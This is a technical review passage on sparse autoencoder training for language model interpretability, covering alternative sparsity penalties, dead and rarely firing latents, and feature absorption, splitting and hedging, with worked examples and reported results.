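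The new penalty improved the trade-off between L0 and loss recovered, often by a wide margin. (Anthropic did not publish squared errors for these runs.) But the latents were much harder to interpret. Anthropic traced the problem to latents that fired too often, which were much more numerous than under L1. The most frequent fired on over 10 per cent of tokens. Varying A and B over a wide range did not help, nor did several small changes to the architecture, and the team stopped pursuing the idea.

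It is unclear why tanh produces such latents. One theory is that L1 works partly because it keeps pushing strong activations down. Anthropic considered the simplest version, in which only the total push towards lower activations matters, and rejected it because a large enough tanh penalty should then have eliminated the frequent latents. That argument is weaker for latents that fire strongly, since raising A hardly affects them. At Bf = 5, A would have to be about 5,500 times as large for the tanh penalty to have the same slope as L1 with the original A. However, a latent that fires on a tenth of all tokens probably fires weakly on many of them, and there a larger A does have an effect.

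Later evidence suggests that penalising strong activations is useful. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines which latents reappear when training starts from a different random seed. With a ReLU and an L1 penalty, 95 to 100 per cent of the 50 most important latents reappeared in every model tested, a higher rate than for the whole dictionary. With three later designs that have no L1 penalty, the rate for the top 50 was 7 to 53 percentage points lower than for the whole dictionary on models whose activations vary mostly along one direction.

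The most relevant experiment on the penalty used a Gated SAE on GPT-2, whose ordinary loss puts no sparsity pressure on the magnitude parameters. Adding a penalty on the final activations raised the share of the top 50 features that reappeared across training runs from 11 to 98 per cent. The fraction of variance unexplained fell slightly, from 0.157 to 0.146, while L0 rose from 56.8 to 59.9. With a weaker penalty, the share was still 89 per cent when the gradient reached only the magnitude parameters, but 10 per cent when the penalty acted only through the shared encoder. The pressure that causes shrinkage may therefore also make different training runs produce more of the same features, although two Gemma models did not show the low recurrence under any training objective.

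### Square roots and lower powers

Riggs and Brinkmann (2024), in *Improving SAE’s by Sqrt()-ing L1 & Removing Lowest Activating Features*, tested the penalty Σ√f_i. Lucia Quirke had tried it earlier and noticed fewer weak, uninterpretable activations. The tests used the residual stream at layer 3 of Pythia-70M, with an expansion factor of 4, 400 million training tokens and no restarts for dead latents.

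At most levels of L0, the square root penalty gave better reconstructions than L1 and did less damage to the language model's predictions, but it did worse once L0 fell to around 15. The length of the reconstructions improved most noticeably, as the slope rule would suggest, and their direction also improved. On a few example inputs, the median activation rose from 0.28 to 0.43.

Riggs and Brinkmann explained that the square root penalizes activations below 1 more than L1 does and activations above 1 less. This is true of the penalty's size, but gradient descent depends on its slope. At equal λ, the square root's slope is steeper than L1's only for activations below 0.25, so it pushes an activation of 0.5 toward zero less strongly than L1 does.

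Taking the square root twice, which gives a penalty of f^¼, worked worse than taking it once. The square root also produced more latents that never fired in the 100,000-token sample, some of which may have been dead. Both results are consistent with the concern about steep slopes near zero, but the post doesn't test that explanation.

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, dealt with the local minima by changing the penalty gradually. Their method, p-annealing, uses

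λ Σ f_i^p

and starts with p = 1, the ordinary L1 penalty. After 10,000 steps, a little over a quarter of the run, p begins to fall in a straight line and ends at 0.2. In early experiments, a low p from the start had tended to leave training stuck. The hope is that L1 first brings the autoencoder close to a good solution, which the less convex penalty then refines.

The coefficient has to change along with p. An activation of 0.01 contributes 0.01 to the sum at p = 1 but 0.40 at p = 0.2, so a coefficient that suits the end of training is far too weak at the beginning. Karvonen and colleagues therefore rescale λ whenever p changes, using recent batches, so that the total penalty stays about the same:

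new λ = old λ × (Σ f_i^p at the old p) / (Σ f_i^p at the new p)

Lowering every activation by 1 per cent reduces Σ f_i^p by about p per cent. For the same total penalty, the pressure to shrink activations is therefore only a fifth as strong at p = 0.2 as at p = 1.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on two small language models trained on transcripts of chess and Othello games. Researchers can list many of the properties of these games that a model probably represents, such as a knight on f3. They trained autoencoders with 4,096 and 8,192 latents on 300 million tokens. For each property, they recorded the F1 score of the latent that detected it best. The F1 score combines precision, the share of the latent's activations that occur when the property is present, with recall, the share of cases with the property in which the latent activates. Coverage is the average of these scores over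 all properties.

With a ReLU encoder, p-annealing consistently outperformed a constant L1 penalty on coverage and on the usual measures of sparsity and reconstruction. Its coverage was similar to that of Gated SAEs, which take more compute to train, though Gated SAEs recovered more of the model's loss in some of the chess comparisons. Both methods clearly reduced shrinkage. The relative reconstruction bias γ, which is 1 when there is no overall shrinkage, was about 0.98 on chess but only about 0.80 on Othello.

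No method found most of the listed properties with single latents. The best coverage was 0.48 for chess pieces and 0.52 for Othello discs, while linear classifiers trained directly on each property scored 0.98 and 0.99.

One detail limits what these results imply for the standard loss. The ReLU autoencoders minimised the unsquared length of the error, so the rule becomes

a = g − λ||x − x̂||φ′(a)

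and the shortfall grows with the total reconstruction error. The Gated SAEs used the squared error, so the comparison between the two methods varies more than the penalty and the encoder.

Later studies continued to use p-annealing for comparison. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) included it among seven designs trained on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, and *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) used the same collection. *SAEBench* found that better scores on sparsity and reconstruction did not reliably lead to better performance on practical tasks, a caution that applies to every penalty in this section.

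### A smooth count of active latents

Farrell's *Experiments with an alternative method to promote sparsity in sparse autoencoders* replaces L1 with

φ(f) = f/(f + ε)

which approaches 1 for any activation much larger than ε. A smaller ε gives a closer approximation to L0, but also a steeper slope at zero, equal to 1/ε. Farrell mostly used ε = 0.2, so the slope is 5 at zero, 0.14 at an activation of 1 and 0.007 at 5. With ε = 0.05, the squared error was very slightly lower, but training needed more tokens.

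Farrell trained five autoencoders on the residual stream of GPT-2 small at layer 1 and compared them with a public autoencoder that Joseph Bloom had trained there with an L1 penalty. Four of the five appear here, with their coefficients as printed:

| Autoencoder | L0 | Mean squared error | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 reference | 14.60 | 0.00110 | 3,777 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 19.34 | 0.00070 | 79 |
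| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 13.76 | 0.00078 | 94 |
| 7 × 10⁻⁵ | 10.95 | 0.00087 | 161 |
| 9 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.27 | 0.00093 | 218 |

The autoencoder with a coefficient of 5 × 10⁻⁵ has an L0 6 per cent lower than the reference and a squared error about 30 per cent lower. But Farrell also dropped the subtraction of b_d before the encoder and added a term that penalises any latent with a density below one in 100,000. Without that term, many latents died and the error was much larger. The improvement therefore can't be attributed entirely to the smooth count.

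The run with a coefficient of 7 × 10⁻⁵ had seven latents that fired on more than a fifth of tokens, while the reference had none. These latents seemed reasonably interpretable on a quick inspection. Several tracked a token's position in the text, and one fired on short prepositions. Farrell also tried tanh, which worked less well than f/(f + ε) but did not produce latents that fired this often. This conflicts with Anthropic's experience, and the two setups differ in too many ways to tell why. Farrell's result suggests that a penalty that levels off need not lead to frequently firing latents.

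The general pattern also appears outside these experiments. *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (2025) compares L1 with a logarithmic penalty, whose slope also falls as activations grow, and finds that the logarithmic penalty separates active from inactive dimensions more clearly.

### Column lengths and the return of tanh

Like L1, all these penalties need some control over the decoder's column lengths. If the columns are free, the length has to go inside the function:

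λ Σ φ(f_i ||d_i||)

If the penalty function is applied to f_i · ||d_i||, the activation times the length of its decoder column, rescaling a latent leaves its penalty unchanged. Multiplying by the length outside the function works only for L1. With √f_i · ||d_i||, for example, an activation of 4 on a column of length 1 gives a penalty of 2. Shrinking the column to length 0.01 and raising the activation to 400 adds the same vector to the reconstruction but lowers the penalty to 0.2, so training would push towards ever larger activations and shorter columns.

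Anthropic used the correct form when it returned to tanh. After the February experiments, it had gone back to L1 for its April 2024 recipe, which listed shrinkage as an open problem. In June, Anthropic found a significant benefit from replacing L1-trained autoencoders with Gated or TopK ones. The recipe that Anthropic published in January 2025 has the penalty

λ Σ tanh(4 f_i ||d_i||)

with a suggested λ of 20, which rises from zero over the whole of training. The encoder uses a JumpReLU with learned thresholds instead of a plain ReLU.

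The slope rule shows how much this penalty differs from L1. Both recipes scale their inputs in the same way, so their settings are comparable. With the April recipe's suggested λ = 5, an isolated latent switches on once g reaches 2.5, and its best activation is then always 2.5 too low. With the 2025 penalty, any activation above about 1 incurs a penalty of almost exactly 20. Switching on an isolated latent therefore lowers the loss once g² exceeds 20, or g about 4.5, and at that strength the bias is negligible. This penalty is close to a count of active latents, which requires activations to jump from zero, as the JumpReLU allows.

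Anthropic did not extensively test the recipe's choices one at a time and published no comparison with L1, so how much tanh contributes is unknown. The recipe also includes a small penalty on latents that don't fire, which Anthropic found very helpful against dead latents.

*Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (Yin, Townsend and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on whether the penalty or the ReLU is the main obstacle. The researchers start from a trained autoencoder and replace its ReLU with an adjustable ratio of two polynomials, with negative outputs set to zero. All latents share this function, which adds only 20 parameters and is initially identical to the ReLU. They then train the whole autoencoder further, including the new function, and replace the L1 penalty with one that holds L0 at its original value.

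Starting from ReLU autoencoders trained with L1, they report these gains:

| Language model | L0 | Squared error removed | Added prediction loss, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 51 | 3.0% | 0.142, 0.101 |
| Pythia-160M | 501 | 75.4% | 0.114, 0.018 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1,272 | 69.2% | 0.031, 0.016 |

The two large reductions come from autoencoders with hundreds of active latents per token, far more than most researchers would want to read. In a separate series on Pythia-160M with 4,096 latents, the reduction was 25 per cent at an L0 of about 40 and 63 per cent at an L0 of about 336.

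Yin and colleagues also repeated the further training with the ReLU held fixed. For a Pythia autoencoder with an L0 of 122, the squared error (multiplied by 100) fell from 2.60 to 2.54, compared with a fall to 1.69 with the adjustable curve. Replacing the L1 penalty thus achieved little while the ReLU remained. The adjustable curve developed a smooth jump near zero, which suggests that the ReLU limited the improvement because a ReLU encoder with a high threshold subtracts that threshold from every activation, whatever the penalty.

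However, the control used only about 4 per cent as much data as the original training, and a ReLU autoencoder trained from the start with a different penalty might adapt better. Yin and colleagues also did not study whether the new latents were easier or harder to interpret, beyond checking that simple classifiers trained on them were as accurate as before (93.71 per cent, compared with 93.69).

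## Dead, very rare and weakly active latents

The L1 penalty, which makes strong activations too low, also acts on latents that have not yet learned anything useful. It can reduce such a latent's activation to zero on every input, and the latent then stops learning.

### How a latent dies

Suppose latent i fires with activation f, and let r be the error that the other latents leave. With a column of length one, the slope of the loss with respect to f is

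2f − 2(d_i·r) + λ

The penalty pushes the activation down with a constant force of λ, however weak the activation already is. Reconstruction pulls it up with a force of 2(d_i·r − f), which is proportional to the error the latent could still remove. With λ = 0.5 and f = 0.1, the forces are:

| d_i·r | Pull from reconstruction | Push from the penalty | Net force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.8 up | 0.5 down | 3.3 up |
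| 0.35 | 0.5 up | 0.5 down | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 down | 0.5 down |
| −0.2 | 0.6 down | 0.5 down | 1.1 down |

Training averages these forces over the inputs on which the latent fires, and the pull on a random column is rarely strong enough. Even for a barely active latent, d_i·r must exceed λ/2, which is 0.25 here. If the error is a single missing feature of strength 2, the column's cosine with that feature must exceed 0.125. In 512 dimensions, only about one random direction in 430 meets this condition.

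The decoder column can improve, because gradient descent turns it towards the reconstruction error each time the latent fires. But the column's gradient is proportional to the activation f, so it shrinks as the penalty lowers f, although Adam partly makes up for this. Once f is zero on every input, the gradients for the encoder row, encoder bias and decoder column are all zero.

In a February 2024 note on dying features, Anthropic blamed the L1 penalty for killing latents before they find a useful direction, and called this a constant struggle. Some indirect support came from a bug in Anthropic's use of "ghost gradients", which give dead latents a training signal through a reconstruction made from those latents alone. The bug marked every latent as dead at the start of training, and fixing it made the ordinary loss worse, so latents seemed to benefit from the extra signal before they had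 died. Ghost gradients helped a lot on one-layer models but made little difference in early tests on larger ones, and Anthropic revised its view of them the next month.

Besides the penalty, the training setup also affects how many latents die. Bricken and colleagues saw more dead latents when the learning rate was too high, the batches were too small, the data were repetitive or training ran for too long. High learning rates make individual updates larger and small batches make them noisier, and a single bad update can permanently stop a latent from activating.

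Cunningham and colleagues had so many dead latents on some MLP layers that the remaining ones no longer formed an overcomplete dictionary. They reported that fewer than half the latents were "active enough" in a dictionary twice as wide as the layer. However, they skipped any latent whose activation varied in fewer than 20 of 50,000 text fragments of 64 tokens each, so some of the skipped latents may have been rare rather than dead. A latent that fires on one token in a million would usually fail this test, and Bricken and colleagues' dictionary had latents that rare.

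### Latents that are dead from the start

Some latents are silent before the penalty has had any effect. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, traced this to the mean of the activation vectors, μ. When all biases start at zero, a latent's dot product with the input has a constant part and a varying part:

w_i·x = w_i·μ + w_i·(x − μ)

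If the constant part is negative and large enough, no input can make the sum positive. Let q be the length of μ divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. For random encoder rows and roughly normal variation, the share of latents that a ReLU keeps at zero on all of 100,000 inputs is

Φ(−4.26/q)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The share is about 0.001 per cent at q = 1, 20 per cent at q = 5 and 39 per cent at q = 15, and it approaches one half as q grows. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, q had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the share of latents that started out dead in this way.

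These latents can recover if b_d moves towards μ, because the encoder sees x − b_d, but this takes a very long time when q is large. Subtracting the mean from the data beforehand avoids the problem. Bricken and colleagues started b_d at the geometric median, which should have much the same effect.

This cause probably matters less for language models than for some other models. The ratio q was below 1 for GPT-2 but about 15 for the protein model AlphaFold3, and Simon and colleagues managed to train autoencoders with no dead latents on every language model they tried. But they mainly used TopK autoencoders, so their result doesn't show that an L1 penalty would also avoid dead latents.

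### Feature starvation and overlapping columns

Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026) call the death of latents during training "feature starvation". In *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, they argue that it happens because strongly overlapping dictionary columns make the best L1 code change too abruptly for a one-step encoder to follow.

If two active latents have decoder columns with a cosine of 0.99, raising one activation by 0.71 and lowering the other by 0.71 moves the reconstruction by only 0.1. Conversely, a change of 0.1 in the input can require both activations to change by 0.71. To separate the two features, an encoder row would need a length of about 7. Chaudhry and colleagues argue that gradient descent keeps the weights too small for this and pushes the unstable latents below their thresholds. They prove results about how the best code responds to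 the input, but they do not prove that an unstable code leads to a dead latent.

Their remedy, the adaptive elastic net, has the loss

½||x − x̂||² + λ₁ Σ w_i f_i + λ₂||f||²

The squared term is meant to make the best code change more smoothly. The weight w_i depends on a running average of latent i's activation, relative to the average for the most active 5 per cent of latents. The weights can range from 0.01 to 10, but stay at 1 early in training so that latents have time to develop.

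The synthetic tests used 1,024 known directions in 256 dimensions, with 16 active at a time. When the directions were independent, few latents died under any of the smooth penalties. This fits the claim that overlap is what causes the trouble. The published tables compare the new method with TopK:

| Data | L0 | Dead latents: TopK, new method | Variance explained: TopK, new method |
|---|---|---|---|
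| Synthetic, strong overlap | about 16 | 97.7%, 40.9% | 0.470, 0.507 |
| Pythia-70M, 4,096 latents | 16–18 | 2.3%, 6.6% | 0.680, 0.632 |
| Pythia-70M, 4,096 latents | 32–34 | 13.9%, 1.3% | 0.760, 0.719 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 131,072 latents | 32–35 | 88.0%, 55.4% | 0.505, 0.199 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 131,072 latents | 126–128 | 80.3%, 39.3% | 0.656, 0.469 |

The TopK autoencoders lacked the auxiliary loss normally used to revive dead latents, so they are a weak baseline. Having more live latents also didn't mean better reconstruction. On Llama at the lower L0, the new method kept about 58,000 latents alive, compared with about 16,000 for TopK, but explained less than half as much variance.

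It is also unclear why the remedy works. Chaudhry and colleagues write that heavily used latents receive a larger penalty, which makes room for the others. Their formula does the opposite, giving a weight of up to 10 to a latent with a low average activation and a weight below 1 to a heavily used one. The squared term also looks too weak to explain the effect. With the coefficient they used on Llama, 0.0001, it would reduce the change of 0.71 in the example by only about 2 per cent. It could matter more when dozens of active columns nearly duplicate one another.

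Chaudhry and colleagues suggest that many of the latents still inactive on Llama represent specialised features, and that training on about 400 million tokens was too short to activate them. If so, no change to the penalty would be enough on its own to make these latents active.

### Restarting dead latents

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues dealt with dead latents by restarting them, which they call resampling. At steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000, they looked for latents that had not fired in the previous 12,500 steps. For each one, they picked an input from a large random sample, favouring inputs with a high loss, and set both the decoder column and the encoder row in the direction of that input. They made the row a fifth as long as the average living latent's row and set the bias to zero, so that the restarted latent would fire weakly and only on similar inputs. They also cleared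 Adam's running averages for these weights.

Resampling lowered the total loss and produced more latents that were probably interpretable. But it caused sudden jumps in the loss, and resampling too often made training diverge. Later methods, such as Brzozowski and Chung's constraint on encoder rows, are meant to prevent latents from dying instead.

### The ultralow-density cluster

Many of Bricken and colleagues' dictionaries also contained latents that were almost dead. In one dictionary, a histogram of the latents' densities had peaks near 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁵. Almost all the latents in the denser group were interpretable, but almost none in the "ultralow density cluster" were. In very wide autoencoders, most latents were in this cluster.

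Resampling would usually miss very rare latents. A check over 12,500 steps covers about 102 million activation vectors, so a latent with a density of 10⁻⁷ fires about ten times in that period and counts as alive. More of these latents died with longer training, which suggests that many were slowly dying. With many latents and a high λ, the two groups often overlapped, so density alone could not always separate them.

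In a comment published with Bricken and colleagues' paper, Neel Nanda reported a similar cluster in his replication. None of his latents were completely dead, but more than half had a density below 10⁻⁴. The encoder rows of these low-density latents nearly all pointed in the same direction, but their decoder columns differed. On one input, 95 per cent of these latents fired at once. The same encoder direction appeared when he trained with another random seed, so he suspected that it reflected something real in the language model, but he couldn't interpret it. When he forced a new autoencoder to avoid that direction, another cluster formed around a different one.

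Anthropic's February 2024 note offers an explanation. Some of the language model's neurons are only weakly active across the dataset. Suppose such a neuron is close to zero on nearly every token and its entry in b_d is 0.1. Subtracting b_d then gives the encoder an input of about −0.1 on those tokens. A weight of 0.5 on this input adds about −0.05 to the dot product almost regardless of the text, which is like lowering the bias by 0.05.

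When a latent with a useless column fires, gradient descent lowers its bias and adjusts its weights on these quiet neurons, which has the same effect as lowering the bias. Its other weights shrink towards zero. This happens to all failing latents, so their encoder rows become similar, while their columns stay close to random because the latents never learned to represent anything. The quiet neurons belong to the language model, which would explain why the direction was the same across seeds. Other combinations of quiet neurons might also explain the new cluster that formed when Nanda blocked the original direction.

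Anthropic confirmed some implications of this account on larger models but presented it only as a possible explanation. If this account is right, the cluster is probably a by-product of training, as Bricken and colleagues had suspected, rather than a hidden feature.

Very rare latents also occur without an L1 penalty. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark on synthetic data, found that in two later designs at low L0, many apparently dead latents fired, but far too rarely for the test for dead latents to detect. A count of dead latents therefore depends on how much data the researchers check.

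### Weak activations

Latents that have learned a useful direction often fire weakly on tokens where their feature is absent. L1 is poorly suited to preventing this because ten latents at 0.1 add as much to the penalty as one latent at 1, even though they add ten times as much to L0. With λ = 0.5, a useless activation of 0.1 adds only 0.05 to the penalty and about 0.01 to the squared error.

The Arabic-script latent is less specific when it is weakly active. When its activation is above 5, 98 per cent of the tokens are Arabic script, but when it is barely active, only 25 per cent are, so a weak activation is not a reliable sign of Arabic. Even these tokens are about 190 times as likely to be Arabic as a random token, because Arabic is so rare in the data.

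Some of those cases may be mislabelled, because Bricken and colleagues identified Arabic automatically from its characters and counted punctuation shared with other scripts as non-Arabic, even inside an Arabic text. They also found a matching latent in a second language model, trained from a different random seed, that was more specific at activations between 0 and 1. So even latents for the same feature can differ in how specific their weak activations are.

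A latent can also activate weakly on tokens that are related to its feature but aren't examples of it. Cunningham and colleagues describe a latent whose strong activations are mostly on apostrophes and whose weaker ones include other punctuation.

Strong activations matter most for explaining the model's predictions. In a one-layer model, a latent's effect on the output scores is roughly proportional to its activation, and most of the Arabic latent's total activation comes from Arabic text. Weak activations are a bigger problem for uses that depend on whether a latent is active, such as measuring L0.

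### Why a higher threshold doesn't solve the problem

An encoder can remove weak firing by raising the latent's threshold, but a ReLU subtracts that threshold from every activation. Suppose a feature gives its latent a dot product of 5, and interference from other features gives a dot product of 1 equally often when the feature is absent. On the interference tokens, the latent has nothing useful to add, so any activation is pure error. With λ = 0.5 and an encoder row of fixed length, the average loss over the two kinds of token is:

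| Threshold | Activation on the feature | Activation on interference | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1 | 2.00 |
| 0.25 | 4.75 | 0.75 | 1.69 |
| 0.75 | 4.25 | 0.25 | 1.44 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.50 |

The best threshold is 0.75, which leaves some false activations and makes the true ones 0.75 too low. Without interference, it would be λ/2, or 0.25. Interference raises it by the strength of the interference times the share of these tokens on which it occurs, here 1 × ½, up to the point where the false activations disappear.

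The gated encoder of Rajamanoharan and colleagues avoids this compromise. In this example, it could block the interference and still give the feature an activation of 5.

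## Features that occur together or imply one another

A gated encoder can correct how strongly a latent fires, but that is little help if the latent stands for the wrong mixture of features. Suppose two features have perpendicular directions of length one and always occur together at strength 1. We can give each feature its own latent, or use one latent whose column lies halfway between them:

| Dictionary | Activations | L1 norm | L0 |
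|---|---|---|---|
| One latent per feature | 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 |
| One merged latent | √2 | 1.41 | 1 |

Both codes reconstruct the input exactly. Merging lowers the L1 norm by 29 per cent and the number of active latents (L0) by 50 per cent, so an L0 penalty would favour merging even more than the L1 penalty does.

If two features always occur together, the data provide no evidence that they are separate, so merging them is hard to call a mistake. But an SAE with spare latents can also reduce its sparsity penalty by using one latent for a combination of features that only sometimes coincide, as the untied SAE in *Broken Latents* did. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) call this feature composition in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, giving the example of a single latent for "red triangle". A thousand features form almost 500,000 pairs, so a larger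 dictionary nearly always has more combinations to learn. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE could in theory reconstruct everything perfectly with an L0 of 1 and still provide no meaningful insight.

Reconstruction error limits merging somewhat, because a merged latent fixes the ratio between its two features. If the features have strengths 1 and 0.5, a latent whose direction is halfway between theirs leaves a squared error of 0.125.

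### Feature absorption

The same reduction in the L1 penalty leads to feature absorption, in which the latent for a general feature stays off when the latent for a more specific one fires. The word "short" always starts with S, so a latent for "short" can fire in place of one for "starts with S". If the general (parent) feature has direction e_1 and the specific (child) feature has direction e_2, the child's decoder column has to include both directions when the parent's latent is off.

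The proof in *A is for Absorption* describes a gradual path from the correct code to the absorbed one. At degree δ, the parent's encoder row is e_1 − δe_2 and the child's decoder column is e_2 + δe_1, which keeps the reconstruction exact. By the paper's calculation, the L1 norm on inputs with both features falls from 2 to 1. But the child's column grows to length √(1 + δ²) along the way, so part of that saving comes from the loophole that unit-length columns close. With the column rescaled to length one, the figures are:

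| δ | Parent's activation | Child's activation | L1 norm | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.12 | 1.62 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1 |

The L1 norm still falls at every step, so the paper's conclusion holds, though the reduction is smaller. L0 doesn't change until the parent latent's activation reaches zero.

Training does find this solution. In the paper, David Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with four latents on four perpendicular features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature (the child) occurred only alongside another (the parent), the parent's latent stopped firing on inputs with the child, and the child's column became a mixture of both directions. The SAE had no spare latents, so absorption, unlike composition, doesn't require them.

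Absorption can also occur when the child usually, but not always, implies the parent. When the child occurred without the parent 5 per cent of the time, the parent's latent still dropped from 1 to 0.67 when both were present. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* reports that absorption under imperfect co-occurrence depends on the strength of the sparsity penalty. This makes sense because a child's column that includes the parent's direction causes an error whenever the child occurs alone.

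### Measuring absorption with spelling

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in the language model Gemma 2 2B using a task with known answers. They gave the model a few solved examples, then asked it for the first letter of a word. For each letter, they trained a probe (a linear classifier) on the residual stream at the word's token and looked for the SAE latents that best identified the same letter. Most of the SAEs came from the public Gemma Scope collection and had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents.

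One latent at layer 3 identified words starting with S with an F1 score of 0.81, but it didn't fire on "short", where a latent specific to that word fired instead. The "short" latent's cosine with the probe's "S" direction was only 0.12, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly and so supplied a similar amount of that direction. Setting it to zero hurt the model's answer far more than zeroing any other latent. After the team removed the "S" direction from that latent's column, zeroing the latent no longer had a significant effect. This is good evidence that the "short" latent carried the spelling information and wasn't just active at the same time.

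To count such cases, the team took words that the probe classified correctly but for which none of the main latents for the letter were active. They then estimated how much zeroing each active latent would lower the correct letter's score relative to the average score of the other letters. A word counted as absorbed if the largest effect exceeded the second largest by at least 1.0 and the latent with the largest effect had a cosine similarity with the probe above 0.025. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words the probe classified correctly.

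Every SAE tested showed some absorption, and the rate was higher in wider SAEs and at lower L0. The measured rate is probably an underestimate, since it leaves out words on which the main latent fires weakly or several latents share the absorbed direction. The measurement also can't cover layers after 17, because by then the model has copied the letter to a later token.

Karvonen and colleagues' benchmark uses a broader measure that includes these partial cases and works at every layer. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) reports average scores on this measure of between 24 and 36 out of 100 (lower is better) for SAEs at four layers of Gemma 2 2B. The spread at each layer was around 20 points, so the score for a particular letter may be far from the average.

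### Feature splitting

Absorption leaves a general latent that fails to activate on some of the inputs it should cover. In feature splitting, several narrower latents in a larger dictionary replace a single general latent in a smaller one. Bricken and colleagues found one latent for base64 text in their dictionary of 512 latents, three in the one with 4,096, and many more in the one with 16,384. Of the three, one responds more strongly to letters, another responds more strongly to digits, and the third responds to base64 that encodes readable text. In one of the larger dictionaries, over a hundred latents responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts.

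The same arithmetic can produce splitting. If every instance of a parent feature comes with one of its children, a parent latent that is silent whenever a child fires never fires at all. The parent's direction then remains only as a part of each child's decoder column. Bussmann and colleagues give the example of a dictionary that may have latents for commas, full stops and question marks but none for punctuation marks in general, even if the model uses that broader category.

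However, some splits reflect real distinctions in the model. The base64 latent for digits promotes another digit as the next token much less than the latent for letters does. This is correct, because the tokeniser would have joined two adjacent digits into one token. Splits are also easier to notice than absorption. For words starting with L, one Gemma Scope SAE had separate latents for the capital and lowercase letter, and a classifier that used both clearly outperformed one that used either alone.

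### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

A dictionary with too few latents has a different problem, in which one latent mixes a parent feature with some of its child. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) call this feature hedging. In *Feature Hedging*, they trained an SAE with a single latent on two perpendicular features. The parent was present on 25 per cent of inputs, and the child on a fifth of those. In both its encoder row and its decoder column, the latent learned the parent's direction plus the child's at about a quarter of the parent's weight.

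We can reproduce that quarter from the squared error alone. When the parent is present, the child is also present a fifth of the time, so a latent that represents only the parent has an average squared error of 0.20. For a tied latent without biases, the best direction gives the child 0.24 times the parent's weight, which lowers the error to 0.15. The mixture raises the average L1 norm by only 2 per cent, and L0 is 1 either way. The mixing therefore comes from the reconstruction term, and a stronger sparsity penalty did not remove it in the experiment.

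Correlation between features is enough for hedging to occur. When the child could occur alone but was more common alongside the parent, the latent mixed the two at an L1 coefficient of 0.001 but not at 0.1. A mixed latent would also fire on the child alone, which a strong penalty discourages. When the features tended not to occur together, the latent included a negative component of the second feature, and raising the penalty did not change this. With two latents, the SAE separated the features perfectly in both cases.

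Language models probably have more features than any current SAE has latents, so the team expected hedging to be normal in SAEs trained on them. They tested this by adding 64 latents to trained SAEs and training further. If an old latent's column had included part of a missing feature's direction, it should lose some of that direction once a new latent represents the feature. Using SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with 128 to 65,536 latents, they compared how much the old columns moved along the new columns with how much they moved along random ones. Hedging was much stronger in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but even the widest showed some. Choosing a small dictionary to avoid absorption therefore increases hedging.

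### Designs that keep the general latent

The best-known remedy for absorption is the Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls. Bussmann and colleagues train nested dictionaries of increasing size, each of which contains the smaller ones and must reconstruct the input on its own. If the smallest dictionary includes the parent's latent but not the child's, turning off the parent's latent when both features are present raises that dictionary's squared error from 1 to 2. This increase outweighs the reduction in the sparsity penalty unless λ is large.

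In a toy model with a tree of features, an ordinary SAE's latents for parent features did not fire when their child features were present, a problem called absorption. A Matryoshka SAE with a ReLU did not have this problem. Absorption also occurred in ordinary SAEs trained on a small model trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on female words and names, including "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent.

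Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct activations slightly less well at equal L0. Some of this loss is unavoidable for any design that prevents absorption. When parent and child features are both present, the absorbed code has the same error as the correct code but an L0 of 1 instead of 2, so it ranks higher on the sparsity–reconstruction frontier.

The other drawback is hedging, which occurs because the inner dictionaries are narrow. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso noticed that hedging adds some of the child's direction to the parent's encoder row, while absorption subtracts it. In a toy model, they made the two effects nearly cancel by giving the inner dictionary a quarter of the usual weight. When the children had different frequencies, no single weight worked for all of them. On Gemma 2 2B, giving each dictionary 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one improved several, but not all, measures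 of how well latents match concepts. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that Matryoshka training also does not ensure that the same features return in every training run.

In the more recent *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) build the hierarchy into the dictionary itself. They allow a child feature to fire only when its parent does, and add a condition on how the two reconstruct the input. They report that the design learns parent–child pairs much better than existing SAEs and remains competitive on several benchmarks.

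### When a merged or split latent is good enough

Some researchers doubt that an SAE has to find one correct set of features. Bricken and colleagues suspected that a model has some ideal set, arranged in tight clusters, and that a small dictionary gives a useful summary of it. If so, finding the right number of latents matters less than it seems. Leask and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They trained a second SAE on the decoder columns of the first and found that the first SAE's latents often break down into combinations of latents from a smaller dictionary. They suggest choosing the dictionary size to suit the task, unless researchers find another method that identifies basic units.

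This is a reasonable defence of splits and combinations that a person can recognise, since "red triangle" accurately describes a latent that fires on red triangles. It is a weaker defence of absorption, because the description "starts with S" is wrong for a latent that doesn't fire on "short", and examples of the latent's strongest activations won't show the exception. Someone who used such a latent to detect deceptive behaviour could miss the cases that have their own latent.

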